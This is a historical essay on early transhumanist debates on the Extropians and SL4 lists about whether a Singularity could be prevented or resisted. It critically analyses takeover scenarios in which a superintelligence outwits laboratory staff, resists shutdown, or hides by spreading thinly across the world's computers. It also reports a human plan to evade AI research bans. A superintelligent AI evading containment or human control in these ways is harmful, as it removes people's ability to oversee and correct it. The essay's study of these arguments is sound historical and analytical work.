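# The early transhumanist claim that nothing local could stop a Singularity, and its influence on AI risk thinking

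## The people, mailing lists and ideas behind the claim

In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, argued about what would happen once a mind more intelligent than any human existed. They called the arrival of such a mind, and the rapid change they expected to follow, the Singularity. Several thought nobody could delay it for long, and several thought no laboratory, government or planet could contain the new intelligence once it arrived. They argued mostly on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, and a few of the people who wrote there later founded some of the first organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

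They also spoke of superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers in the 1990s called such a mind a "Power", a word they took from Vernor Vinge's novels.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The argument behind the claim is older than the mailing lists. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would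 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and wrote in his first sentence that human survival depends on building it early. He guessed that it would run on a very large artificial neural network and learn by reinforcement, much as a child does. He thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that it was uncertain whether this value was positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

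Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, took up Good's condition that the machine be docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Anyone who assumes the machine will be docile can treat the intelligence explosion as an engineering project with large benefits, but without that assumption the question is whether people could stop it at all. People on the mailing lists later took up that question.

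Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, along with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
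- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge gave the number of possible routes to the Singularity as one reason to be confident that it would occur. He grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification", and suspected that it was a much easier route than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

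Vinge based his case for speed on a comparison between humans and animals. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such simulations much faster still would be as different from humans as humans are from the lower animals. He was describing thinking, and gave no rate for work that has to happen in a workshop or laboratory. He also recognized that speed alone might not achieve much. He called a human-level mind on a fast clock "weak superhumanity", and doubted that running a dog's mind for a thousand years would produce any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better kind of mind, which he admitted he could not describe.

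Before Vinge used the word "singularity", Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and he changed the meaning to make superhuman intelligence essential. Other writers kept using the word for accelerating progress in general, or for the point past which nobody can predict anything, so people often misunderstood one another.

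The essay is less certain than its opening lines. Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against thinking machines, and he described a 1992 workshop on how to build one. Most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could mean that computers of the time were too weak by a factor of ten billion. If the minority were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. But he also wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any attempt to forbid it.

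### Molecular nanotechnology

The other idea that readers of the lists took for granted was molecular nanotechnology, which came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he described machines of roughly molecular size that would put molecules into place one by one and could make almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. In the 1990s, this technology existed only on paper. The copying matters to the argument about the Singularity because a population of machines that keeps doubling goes from one to trillions in about forty doublings. A superintelligence that controlled the first machine might therefore soon have a great deal of physical power.

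Some people also counted nanotechnology as a separate path to the Singularity. In the exchange between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on the Extropians list, John Clark listed it alongside AI, added quantum computers as a possible third path, and remarked that "you only need one path to go somewhere".

### The Extropians

Max More, a British-born philosopher, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a friend who wrote under the name Tom Morrow. They then set up the Extropy Institute in California, and the institute ran the mailing list. New subscribers received a welcome text, which survives in a 1996 post, *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. It defines extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, vitality, opportunity, and capacity for growth". It lists topics including nanotechnology, space colonisation, "rational ethics", art and the economics of accelerating change. According to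 the text, anyone who finds these ideas appealing may already be an Extropian.

Contributors to the list included More; Robin Hanson, an economist; Anders Sandberg, a Swede who was training in neuroscience; Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP; and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had not yet finished his doctorate. Robert Bradbury sketched computers that would use up the matter of whole solar systems. Billy Brown regularly joined the arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager with no degree, was probably the most insistent advocate of the Singularity among them. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent web interface to the archive, repeats in its introduction a list of notable members that also includes Julian Assange, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Szabo.

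Most of the regulars liked technology and distrusted governments. More's statement of extropian principles included "spontaneous order", a phrase that readers of the economist Friedrich Hayek use for order that arises without a planner. Someone with this outlook, who already believed that no state could control markets or encryption, could easily conclude the same about AI. But the same outlook also produced sceptics. Hanson and More both thought a superintelligence would have to operate within an economy, and both doubted that it would change everything overnight.

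### The 1998 discussion of Vinge

Hanson made the most serious attempt of the period to clarify the idea. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that the thousands of conversations about the Singularity had rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people, including Good, Drexler, Minsky, Freeman Dyson and Hans Moravec, to comment on Vinge's writings. His announcement to the list, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), set a limit of 1,500 words each. Thirteen people sent comments, most of them list regulars or science-fiction writers. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the debate on the Extropians list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted a version with eight contributors in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

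Participants disagreed even about whether the Singularity was still in the future. Damien Sullivan argued that firms and markets were already superhuman intelligences in the sense that matters, since they produce things like the Boeing 747 that no single person fully understands. Finney criticized the popular comparison of humans facing a superintelligence to insects facing humans. He pointed out that a butterfly doesn't understand people but avoids them quite successfully, and that humans might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

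Vinge's own contribution was modest. He reduced his point to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than those of the past. Neither statement covered how fast this would happen or whether anyone could resist it. He also sorted the possible futures into three groups: no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In what became the standard usage, a hard takeoff lasts minutes to weeks and a soft one lasts years or decades. If forced to bet, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff among fine-grained networked systems as most likely, and no Singularity second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software.

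Hanson then gave up ("O.K. Uncle", he wrote). He had assumed that Vinge held a specific, testable theory, and now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come with superhumans. Hanson said that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was not willing to elaborate on them or defend them. This reading is somewhat harsh, since Vinge had written a whole essay on the subject. Still, Vinge was the best-known proponent of the Singularity and did not treat its suddenness as part of the concept, so people who took suddenness or unstoppability for granted had to get that idea from somewhere else.

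### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Much of the thinking behind the claim came from Yudkowsky. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. His main technical idea was the seed AI, a program built to improve its own design. Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine that already surpassed every human designer. A seed AI could start well below human level, because it only had to be good enough at rewriting itself.

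In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the Extropians at their height as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but relayed complaints that the members talked too little about what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do it, and that too many of the posts were poor. His remedy was a new mailing list that would appeal to Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers who had only a slight interest in the Singularity.

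The SL4 mailing list followed within a year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the Singularity, which was the top level of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised to sort people by how advanced a future they could accept. In its notice of the scale, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". A reader's level is probably the one below which everything seems boring and above which everything looks flaky. Having heard of a technology does not count. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that the scale measures what no longer shocks a person, so someone at level two can think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair".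 He placed New Age believers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them.

The name thus worked as an entry requirement, since SL4 subscribers were supposed to be past finding superintelligence incredible. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it was moderated and preferred advanced topics to the basics. SL4's website described its chat room, unlike the mailing list, as "sometimes newbie-friendly". SL4 stayed on good terms with the older Extropians list, and the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first chat. A former subscriber to both lists, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembered SL4 as a split from the Extropians for people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking material, with general AI as the biggest subject.

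On 27 July 2000, less than six months after the first SL4 email, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Atkins and the Internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The founders meant to bring about superintelligence, and only later came to see preventing a disaster as the main task. Because Yudkowsky ran the list and was the institute's leading thinker, anyone who argued with him on SL4 was in practice arguing about the institute's plans.

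### What the archives can prove

Much of this correspondence is still online. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in both lists, hosts copies of the two archives, and other copies of the Extropians posts exist elsewhere. Hanson's reply in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), for instance, is in both Wei Dai's copy and Hanson's own selection of fifteen posts. The SL4 material goes back almost to the list's start and includes a message by Greg A (2000) from March of that year, when the list still ran on Onelist, a free commercial service.

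Dated posts are good evidence of who made an argument and when, and often of who objected the next day, but they are poor evidence of what members in general believed. Most subscribers to any mailing list read without writing, and nobody seems to have polled them on whether the Singularity was unstoppable. A few people wrote a great deal, which makes their opinions look more common than they may have been. SL4's moderators also discouraged newcomers' questions and repeats of basic arguments, so when a claim went unchallenged there, readers may have agreed with it or may have known not to reopen it on the list.

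## What was claimed, and the two claims it contains

The idea that nothing local could stop a Singularity contains two claims. The prevention claim is that no local barrier can keep people from building a superintelligence. The resistance claim is that once a superintelligence exists, no local barrier can stop it from pursuing its goals. A local barrier is one that applies only in some places, such as one laboratory's precautions, one country's laws, one planet's defences or the limits of one solar system.

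Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a superintelligence would be irresistible, but nobody can build one without a kind of chip that only one country makes. A law in that country could keep superintelligence from ever existing, so the resistance claim would be true and the prevention claim false. A worldwide ban might also work, however powerful a superintelligence would be. Such a ban isn't a local barrier, so someone could accept the prevention claim and still hope for one. Neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky did. Vinge thought competition would defeat any prohibition.

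Suppose instead that thousands of groups can build a superintelligence cheaply, but that it needs money, suppliers and slow experiments just as a company does. Nobody could prevent its creation, but ordinary institutions could still hold it in check. Some contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion came close to this view. More, for example, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive but expected the economy around a superintelligence to slow it down. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, assumed for the sake of argument that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves within a few decades, but still thought it far from certain that the machines would take control. He pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for President, and wrote that the machines might have neither the inclination nor the capacity to take control.

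Different policies follow from the two claims. If only the resistance claim is true, people who fear superintelligence should put their effort into a ban. If only the prevention claim is true, they can let it come and rely on laws, competition and the police. If both are true, all they can do is try to influence the superintelligence's goals. Vinge separated the questions in the abstract of his 1993 essay, asking first whether such progress is avoidable and then, if it isn't, whether people can guide events so as to survive.

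### What Yudkowsky wrote, and when

Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" is an early source for the part of the argument about speed. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading a sentence in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* about a place in history where extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life". The essay followed a few months later. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it to the Extropians list on 18 November as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He said it also explained why discussing life after the Singularity is futile and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He did not mention planets, solar systems or barriers in this summary.

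The essay opens with a question that Papworth (2005) quoted in her blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. If computing speeds double every two years, what happens once AIs running on those computers do the research? If each doubling takes two years of work as the researchers experience time, human-level AIs would need two calendar years for their first doubling. They would then run twice as fast, so they would finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed would reach infinity four years after AIs matched human researchers, unless physical limits got in the way.

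The calculation assumes that doublings never get harder, and Hanson objected to assumptions of this kind in 1998. Even if the arithmetic is right, it shows only how soon the AIs would become fast, not whether anyone could unplug them. Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001, still opened with the same question.

He came closest to stating the whole claim in his comment for Hanson's discussion. The comment was online by 17 August 1998, the day Hanson told the list about the coming debate. Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and then took up the questions that people usually ask. Will the Singularity really happen? "Yes". Can the Singularity be avoided? "No". What will life be like afterwards? "Mu", a Zen reply to a question that rests on a mistaken assumption. He also listed three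 "facts":

- The Singularity happens to every intelligent species, and it will happen to humans.
- Its last stage is rapid and complete. Once a seed AI starts improving itself, the process can take a fraction of a second.
- It leaves little of present life behind. Human civilisation will not survive it, and "superior force" will annul whatever evolution has dictated.

He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the next day's sunrise were the last before "the Earth and Sun are reshaped into computing elements".

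Yudkowsky qualified all this more than his one-word answers suggest. He introduced the "facts" by remarking that English has no word for "informed guess". He also admitted that a species could avoid the Singularity in one way, by dying out first, for example through nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology. And he had no evidence that the Singularity happens to everyone, because nobody has found even one other civilisation. He noticed this difficulty himself, and in late 1999 wrote that he could see no outcome of the Singularity that could already have happened a few hundred thousand times in the universe, which was the smallest number of intelligent species he thought anyone should expect.

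Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, asked the list whether the Singularity was inevitable or contingent. Yudkowsky replied on 8 April 1999 that it was "Absolutely contingent". The contingency he had in mind was grey goo, meaning self-copying nanomachines that consume the planet, so the reply was less of a retreat from his "No" of the year before than it appears to be. If anyone survived, he expected the survivors to reach the Singularity eventually, and if they never reached it, he expected someone to blow up the planet. He wrote, "There are no realistic stable states except those two". He used the same standard in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), where failure means an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. This is an extreme form of the prevention claim, because almost nothing short of extinction counts as prevention.

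Other posts are about speed and scale. On 30 August 1999 someone on the list suggested that the approach to the Singularity would be a period of turmoil, and Yudkowsky disagreed. He asked readers to imagine a worldwide computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a poorly secured laboratory at Zyvex, a company trying to develop molecular nanotechnology. It would all be over "before anyone has time to panic", he wrote, adding "Or at least that's the idea".

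On 16 August 2001, in a thread named after his essay, Yudkowsky estimated how long it would take to get a superintelligence from a Moon made of computronium, a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as matter can. He proposed using blind evolution, in which trillions of simple neural networks would compete in a game and the program would mutate and recombine the players' genetic code. If the artificial neurons ran a billion times faster than human ones, and each generation lasted a billion firings, about two hundred generations would pass every second. He expected a superintelligence within a million generations, which would take 5,000 seconds, or less than an hour and a half. He called the method "hideously immoral" and would consider it only if intelligent life were doomed anyway.

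None of these texts contains an argument that a superintelligence could overcome every barrier on a planet or in a solar system. In them, the Earth, Sun and Moon are raw material, and the Solar System is the area a disaster would have to sterilise. Yudkowsky seems to have assumed that once the process started, nobody would be in a position to object. People who attribute to him the full claim, which rises from laboratory to state to planet to solar system, are combining things he wrote on separate occasions and adding a step he left out.

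### The argument in five premises

With that step put back, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence.
2. It will improve too fast for anyone to intervene.
3. Greater intelligence defeats greater resources.
4. A superintelligence can soon manipulate matter on a planetary scale.
5. Nothing in the solar system or in physics confines it.

The prevention claim depends almost entirely on the premise that someone will build it, as long as "someone" includes people the barrier doesn't reach. Speed supports the claim slightly, because a laboratory that starts a seed AI might still switch it off before it becomes superintelligent, but not if the AI gets through the intermediate stages overnight. The claim doesn't depend on speed, though, since even if every laboratory had plenty of time to stop, a single one that preferred to continue would be enough.

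The resistance claim depends on the premise that intelligence defeats resources, whatever the barrier, and larger barriers require further premises. A superintelligence might get past a laboratory's precautions just by outwitting the staff, but it would probably also need nanotechnology to overcome a whole planet's defences. Only the version about solar systems requires the last premise. A fast takeoff makes the resistance claim easier to believe, because a slow one would give people time to arm themselves or build rival AIs. Still, if intelligence is a large enough advantage, a superintelligence that arrived slowly would also win.

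The premise about physics is too strong if taken literally. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept limits, and when he mentioned a theoretical maximum for computing with atoms in October 1997, he immediately asked "Whose theory?" Others on the list readily accepted some limits. A contributor to the thread *Migrating SI* in March 1999 assumed that a superintelligence would have only the mass of the solar system to work with, nearly all of it in the Sun. The contributor thought turning the Sun into a neutron star would be "mere" engineering on a huge scale, whereas travelling faster than light would require new physics. The resistance claim can still hold under such limits, as long as they leave a superintelligence able to do far more than its opponents can.

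### Brown's conditional version

The best short statement of the argument comes from Billy Brown, who didn't think its conclusion was likely. Sandberg had raised objections to the scenario in which an AI rapidly becomes godlike, and on 7 January 1999 Brown answered by restating his case. He wrote that the scenario was neither inevitable "or even the most likely one", and that it became a serious possibility only under six conditions:

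1. Humans can build an algorithmic AI that writes software as well as a human does.
2. Nobody builds the first one until hardware much faster than the human mind is available, which he guessed would happen between 2010 and 2020.
3. The first one arrives before the enhancement of human intelligence is well under way.
4. Beings far more intelligent than humans are possible.
5. Higher intelligence doesn't require an extraordinary explosion in computing power. Doubling it might take two, ten or even a hundred times the speed, but not some astronomical multiple.
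6. The advantage in resources that a slower and less intelligent side needs in order to win grows exponentially with the gap between the two sides.

"Discard any one of these, and you no longer have a problem", he wrote. If all six are true, the situation is very unstable.

The argument depends largely on the second condition. On slow hardware, the first AI programmer would be just one more programmer, but on very fast hardware it could do years of programming in days or minutes, even though its code would be no better than a person's. Brown thought the AI would then learn to use its hardware to think better as well as faster, and would soon be beyond human experience. He expected people to fail to prevent this partly because they wouldn't try. He thought there would be a moment when they could still shut the AI down safely, but that the average researcher wouldn't want to and "Eliezer certainly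 won't".

An argument that needs six plausible conditions to all be true is weaker than it seems. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six being true would be only about 26 per cent. Brown gave no figures, and his conditions are probably not independent, but he clearly understood the general point.

He was less convincing when he said that discarding any one condition removes the problem. If the first AI programmer arrives while hardware is still slow, hardware may get faster later, so people have gained time and perhaps nothing else. If human enhancement comes first, the enhanced humans may themselves become superintelligent, which Vinge would also have counted as a Singularity. Brown's conditions also cover only the part of the five-premise argument about whether a vastly superior mind could appear suddenly and outmanoeuvre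 everyone. For what happens next, he referred to a scenario everyone in the thread already knew, so he offered no separate conditions for nanotechnology or the limits of the solar system.

### Kinds of barrier

The obstacles that people discussed on the list were legal, technical, military, physical or motivational, and they don't all bear on the same claim.

A ban on research is a legal barrier, and bears on prevention. Yudkowsky doubted that transhumanists could enforce even the rules they wanted for nanotechnology. In an exchange that Eugene Leitl (2000) forwarded to the Extropians list as *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky described defence against grey goo as a problem of cooperation or "enforcement", and credited advocates of the Singularity with the idea of "bypassing the whole problem via superintelligence". He was relying on the resistance claim, since a superintelligence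 that others could resist would be no better than a government at enforcing rules. Leitl answered that people would then be swallowed by a "Behemoth" instead of dying by a thousand cuts. He asked how anyone could guarantee that the new mind would keep to its constraints while its complexity grew by many orders of magnitude.

A technical barrier would be a point at which an AI can no longer improve itself. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky took seriously More's suggestion that human-level AI might not lead quickly to anything greater. He noted that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which could mean a universal bottleneck exists at that level. He thought the bottleneck was more likely to come earlier, before the AI understood its own architecture, and guessed that a seed AI could be stuck at human level for ten years at most. But he wrote several times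 that More "could be right". Such a barrier would delay superintelligence everywhere. It would be local only if it came from one project's poor design or shortage of computers.

Bradbury proposed a military barrier in May 2002. He argued that an AI that transcends quickly has to be concentrated in one place, because signals can't travel faster than light, and that a concentrated AI uses a lot of power and gives off much heat. He thought existing detection systems would notice it, and people could then unplug it or sterilise it with radiation. He allowed that an AI might hide by spreading itself thinly, for example by taking 1 per cent of the processing time of every computer on Earth. His objection is to the resistance claim, and it would apply even if nobody could prevent such an AI from starting up.

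Distance is a physical barrier. On 25 March 1999 a subscriber who called himself den Otter read Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and concluded that some people should get out of harm's way. He wanted a space vehicle that could keep them alive for at least ten years, or a colony on Mars. Yudkowsky replied the same day that there was effectively no chance of some humans transcending while others died, so "We're all in this together". If a superintelligence wanted the solar system's matter, Mars would probably not be far enough away. A contributor to *Post Singularity Earth* in May 2002 accepted that physical growth has speed limits, but still expected the Sun to dim within only a few years, with small rocks used up first and the Moon soon afterwards.

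With a motivational barrier, by contrast, a superintelligence leaves people alone because it has no wish to interfere, not because anything obstructs it. Yudkowsky collected many of these on 7 September 1998 in a *List of Zone Barriers*, his name for the reasons why superintelligence might leave the human world largely untouched. He took the name from a Vinge novel in which superhuman thought is possible only at the edge of the galaxy. He posted fourteen entries and asked readers for more. The version in *Singularity Analysis* has sixteen, each with a rough judgement of its probability.

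Only two of the sixteen are things people could arrange themselves, and he rated both "very slightly plausible". In one, all of humanity enhances itself in step, which he thought would fail because some people would cheat. In the other, whoever first masters nanotechnology confiscates everyone else's advanced technology and declares a thousand-year holiday. The two entries he rated highest, at "moderate probability", depend on what the superintelligence does. It might find a way out of our universe and leave, or it might conclude that all goals are worthless and stop acting.

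The resistance claim is compatible with either outcome because it does not specify what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky admitted in the same document that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" what it would want, although he was fairly confident that it would discard arbitrary goals in favour of rational ones. He also listed "weird motivations", the possibility that superintelligences might end up with essentially arbitrary goals after all, perhaps even ones programmed by humans. He rated this "very slightly plausible" too.

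## Whether anyone could keep superintelligence from being built

The main argument that no one could prevent superintelligence takes up one paragraph of Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge wrote that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation was so compelling that a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

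Vinge made the same argument about building safety rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, into a superhuman machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

### Why fear might not stop a race

One difficulty is that Vinge also thought the machine would be nobody's tool. If that's true, a country that builds one gains no advantage over its rivals, and a government in deadly fear of the machine has no reason to race for it. In an ordinary arms race, each side wants the weapon whatever the other side does, but if both sides expect the weapon to kill its owner, each would rather go without. An agreement not to build it could then last as long as both sides keep expecting this.

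Vinge can answer that his argument covers every advance in automation, including the machines that come before superintelligence, which are useful and do what their owners want. A government that wanted to stop just short of superintelligence would have to know where that point was, but he expected the decisive step to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who took it.

Vinge's other route to the Singularity, intelligence amplification, would be even harder to ban. He wrote that it was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, designing interfaces that people could use away from a desk, and writing better software for groups. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. To prevent this, a government would have to outlaw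 much of ordinary computing. But people have since acquired portable computers, group software and a far larger Internet, and these haven't made them superhuman in Vinge's sense. A ban aimed only at AI might therefore be more effective than he thought.

Vinge thought people could choose the Singularity's initial conditions even if they couldn't prevent it. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger.

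### Yudkowsky's two outcomes

Unlike Vinge, who argued from rivalry, Yudkowsky argued from the alternatives to a Singularity. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, which Hanson put online in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he wrote that a species could avoid the Singularity only by going extinct, and he listed "imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs" as one cause of extinction. He granted that one species in a thousand (apparently a figure of speech) might stay on the threshold for a long time. But he thought that humans were too competitive to be that species, that no deliberate action could change this, and that trying would only raise the chance of "another dead world circling its sun forever".

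David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction author, gave a milder version in the same discussion. He believed a Singularity was very likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, and he thought only rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save everyone. This is a good reason to hope for a Singularity but hardly evidence that one will happen.

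In April 1999, Yudkowsky called the Singularity "absolutely contingent", but he still recognised only two stable outcomes, a Singularity or a dead planet. "The Plan to Singularity" relies on this view. It counts only the end of all intelligent life in the Solar System as complete failure, though Yudkowsky conceded that billions of deaths would probably be "at least a partial failure". He thought a nuclear war would set humanity back ten to fifty years, after which the survivors would face much the same choice between AI and nanotechnology. In case of such a war, he proposed an "Australian Backup Initiative" to preserve knowledge of AI, and perhaps a time capsule that could survive a thousand years without civilisation.

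If even a nuclear war would only delay superintelligence, a law in one country would delay it very little. To prevent superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, a barrier has to stop everyone permanently, because only one attempt to build it has to succeed. One of his rules for planning was to assume that in any large group "at least one will take the undesirable action you're worried about".

A simple calculation shows why Yudkowsky still cared about delays, though the figures are not his. Suppose that each year there is a 4 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence and a 1 per cent chance that humanity destroys itself first. One of these will happen after about 20 years on average, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be superintelligence. Now suppose that a law halves the annual chance of superintelligence to 2 per cent. The average wait rises to about 33 years, but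 the chance of ever getting a superintelligence falls to 67 per cent, and the chance of extinction rises from 20 to 33 per cent. For someone who believes that superintelligence would be good and that the danger from other technologies is constant, delay is therefore harmful.

Both beliefs are open to question. A delay could improve the odds if people used the extra years to make war less likely or the eventual AI safer. The calculation also leaves out any third outcome, such as a world that survives and permanently forbids superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a world unrealistic, mainly because of nanotechnology. He estimated that without intervention nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, and he expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. He therefore wanted AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Nobody has yet built the self-copying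 machines he feared, so the deadline that made delay look so dangerous no longer applies.

### How to get round a ban

In the plan, Yudkowsky also explained how to get round a ban on AI. He thought the United States was unlikely to pass a complete, enforceable ban unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected smaller obstacles, such as a ban on government funding or a duty to disclose research. If a law became too inconvenient, the project would move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He wanted copies of its materials kept in several countries and its programmers ready to go underground and submit code anonymously using encryption. He saw a slight chance that legislators would give up on a ban if they knew the project would just leave and take its benefits elsewhere, a threat that uses Vinge's argument about competition.

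Yudkowsky was just as worried about the board of his own future institute. In his "nightmare scenario", a seed AI is almost ready to run and the board members lose their nerve. To guard against this, he proposed open-source code and contracts that would let the staff leave together and continue the work elsewhere.

He could plan like this because he thought AI would be cheap. He estimated that the project could start with about $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. Later he wanted a couple of dozen people, who he thought could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time. If superintelligence needed only a few dozen people and some rented computers, a government would struggle to find everyone working on it. But after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete and that a private team would now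 design the seed AI, without the open-source method. A board or a court can stop a private team much more easily than a project whose code has spread around the world.

### Collapse and failed software

Some people on the Extropians list thought the Singularity might not arrive even if nobody tried to prevent it. On 30 September 1996, Chris Hind told the list that it was very near and that "you or I can do nothing to stop it even if we wanted to". He asked whether someone would have to hire a hitman to kill Drexler. Sandberg answered that Drexler's death might have the opposite effect, by attracting media attention, and described what he considered a more realistic way to stop the Singularity.

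His example, "House of Cards", came from a scenario-planning exercise. An earthquake in Tokyo, or something far more trivial, causes an international stock market crash. Some banks and insurance companies fail, and others follow because insurers insure one another. People lose their savings and jobs, and governments have no money left for welfare because they are rescuing the remaining banks. People form armed communities to protect themselves, which frightens governments into spending even more on police and soldiers. The participants ended up with a world of farming communities and neo-feudal states, in which Mongolia seemed developed by comparison. Nobody there can do advanced research, because nobody can buy purified enzymes or rely on electricity. At best, Drexler would be building generators or looking after the sick.

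Sandberg concluded that this might not prevent the Singularity, but would "delay it considerably". He was more cautious about how likely the scenario was, reporting that one participant had found it the most realistic of the set, while the economist in the group had found it less likely than the others. Hanson was tempted to agree with the economist. Sandberg had also suggested that built-in delays in stock markets could stop a crash from spreading, and Hanson replied that such delays could easily make things much worse. Sandberg then explained that scenario planners don't normally assign probabilities, and that he meant the story as a warning. The story is most useful as a challenge to the assumption behind Hind's remark. Transhumanist predictions relied on decades of continued economic and social growth, which Sandberg pointed out nobody could be sure of.

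*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes four futures, three of them based on what might happen to the exponential improvement of computer hardware. It gives "Maybe, preventing the future" as one possible use of such scenarios. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how the Singularity might fail to occur. In a scenario Vinge calls the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody works out how to write the necessary software, and large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that they have no use for, so manufacturers slow down and hardware stagnates before reaching any physical limit. The Singularity still has not happened by 2040.

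For the long period after that, Vinge offered three possibilities. Countries might return to a nuclear stand-off and eventually fight. In a "Golden Age", population would fall peacefully and everyone would become prosperous. In the "Wheel of Time", civilisation would repeatedly collapse and recover, which Vinge feared was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe. Companies now spend so much on AI chips that the 2020s don't look much like his "Age of Failed Dreams".

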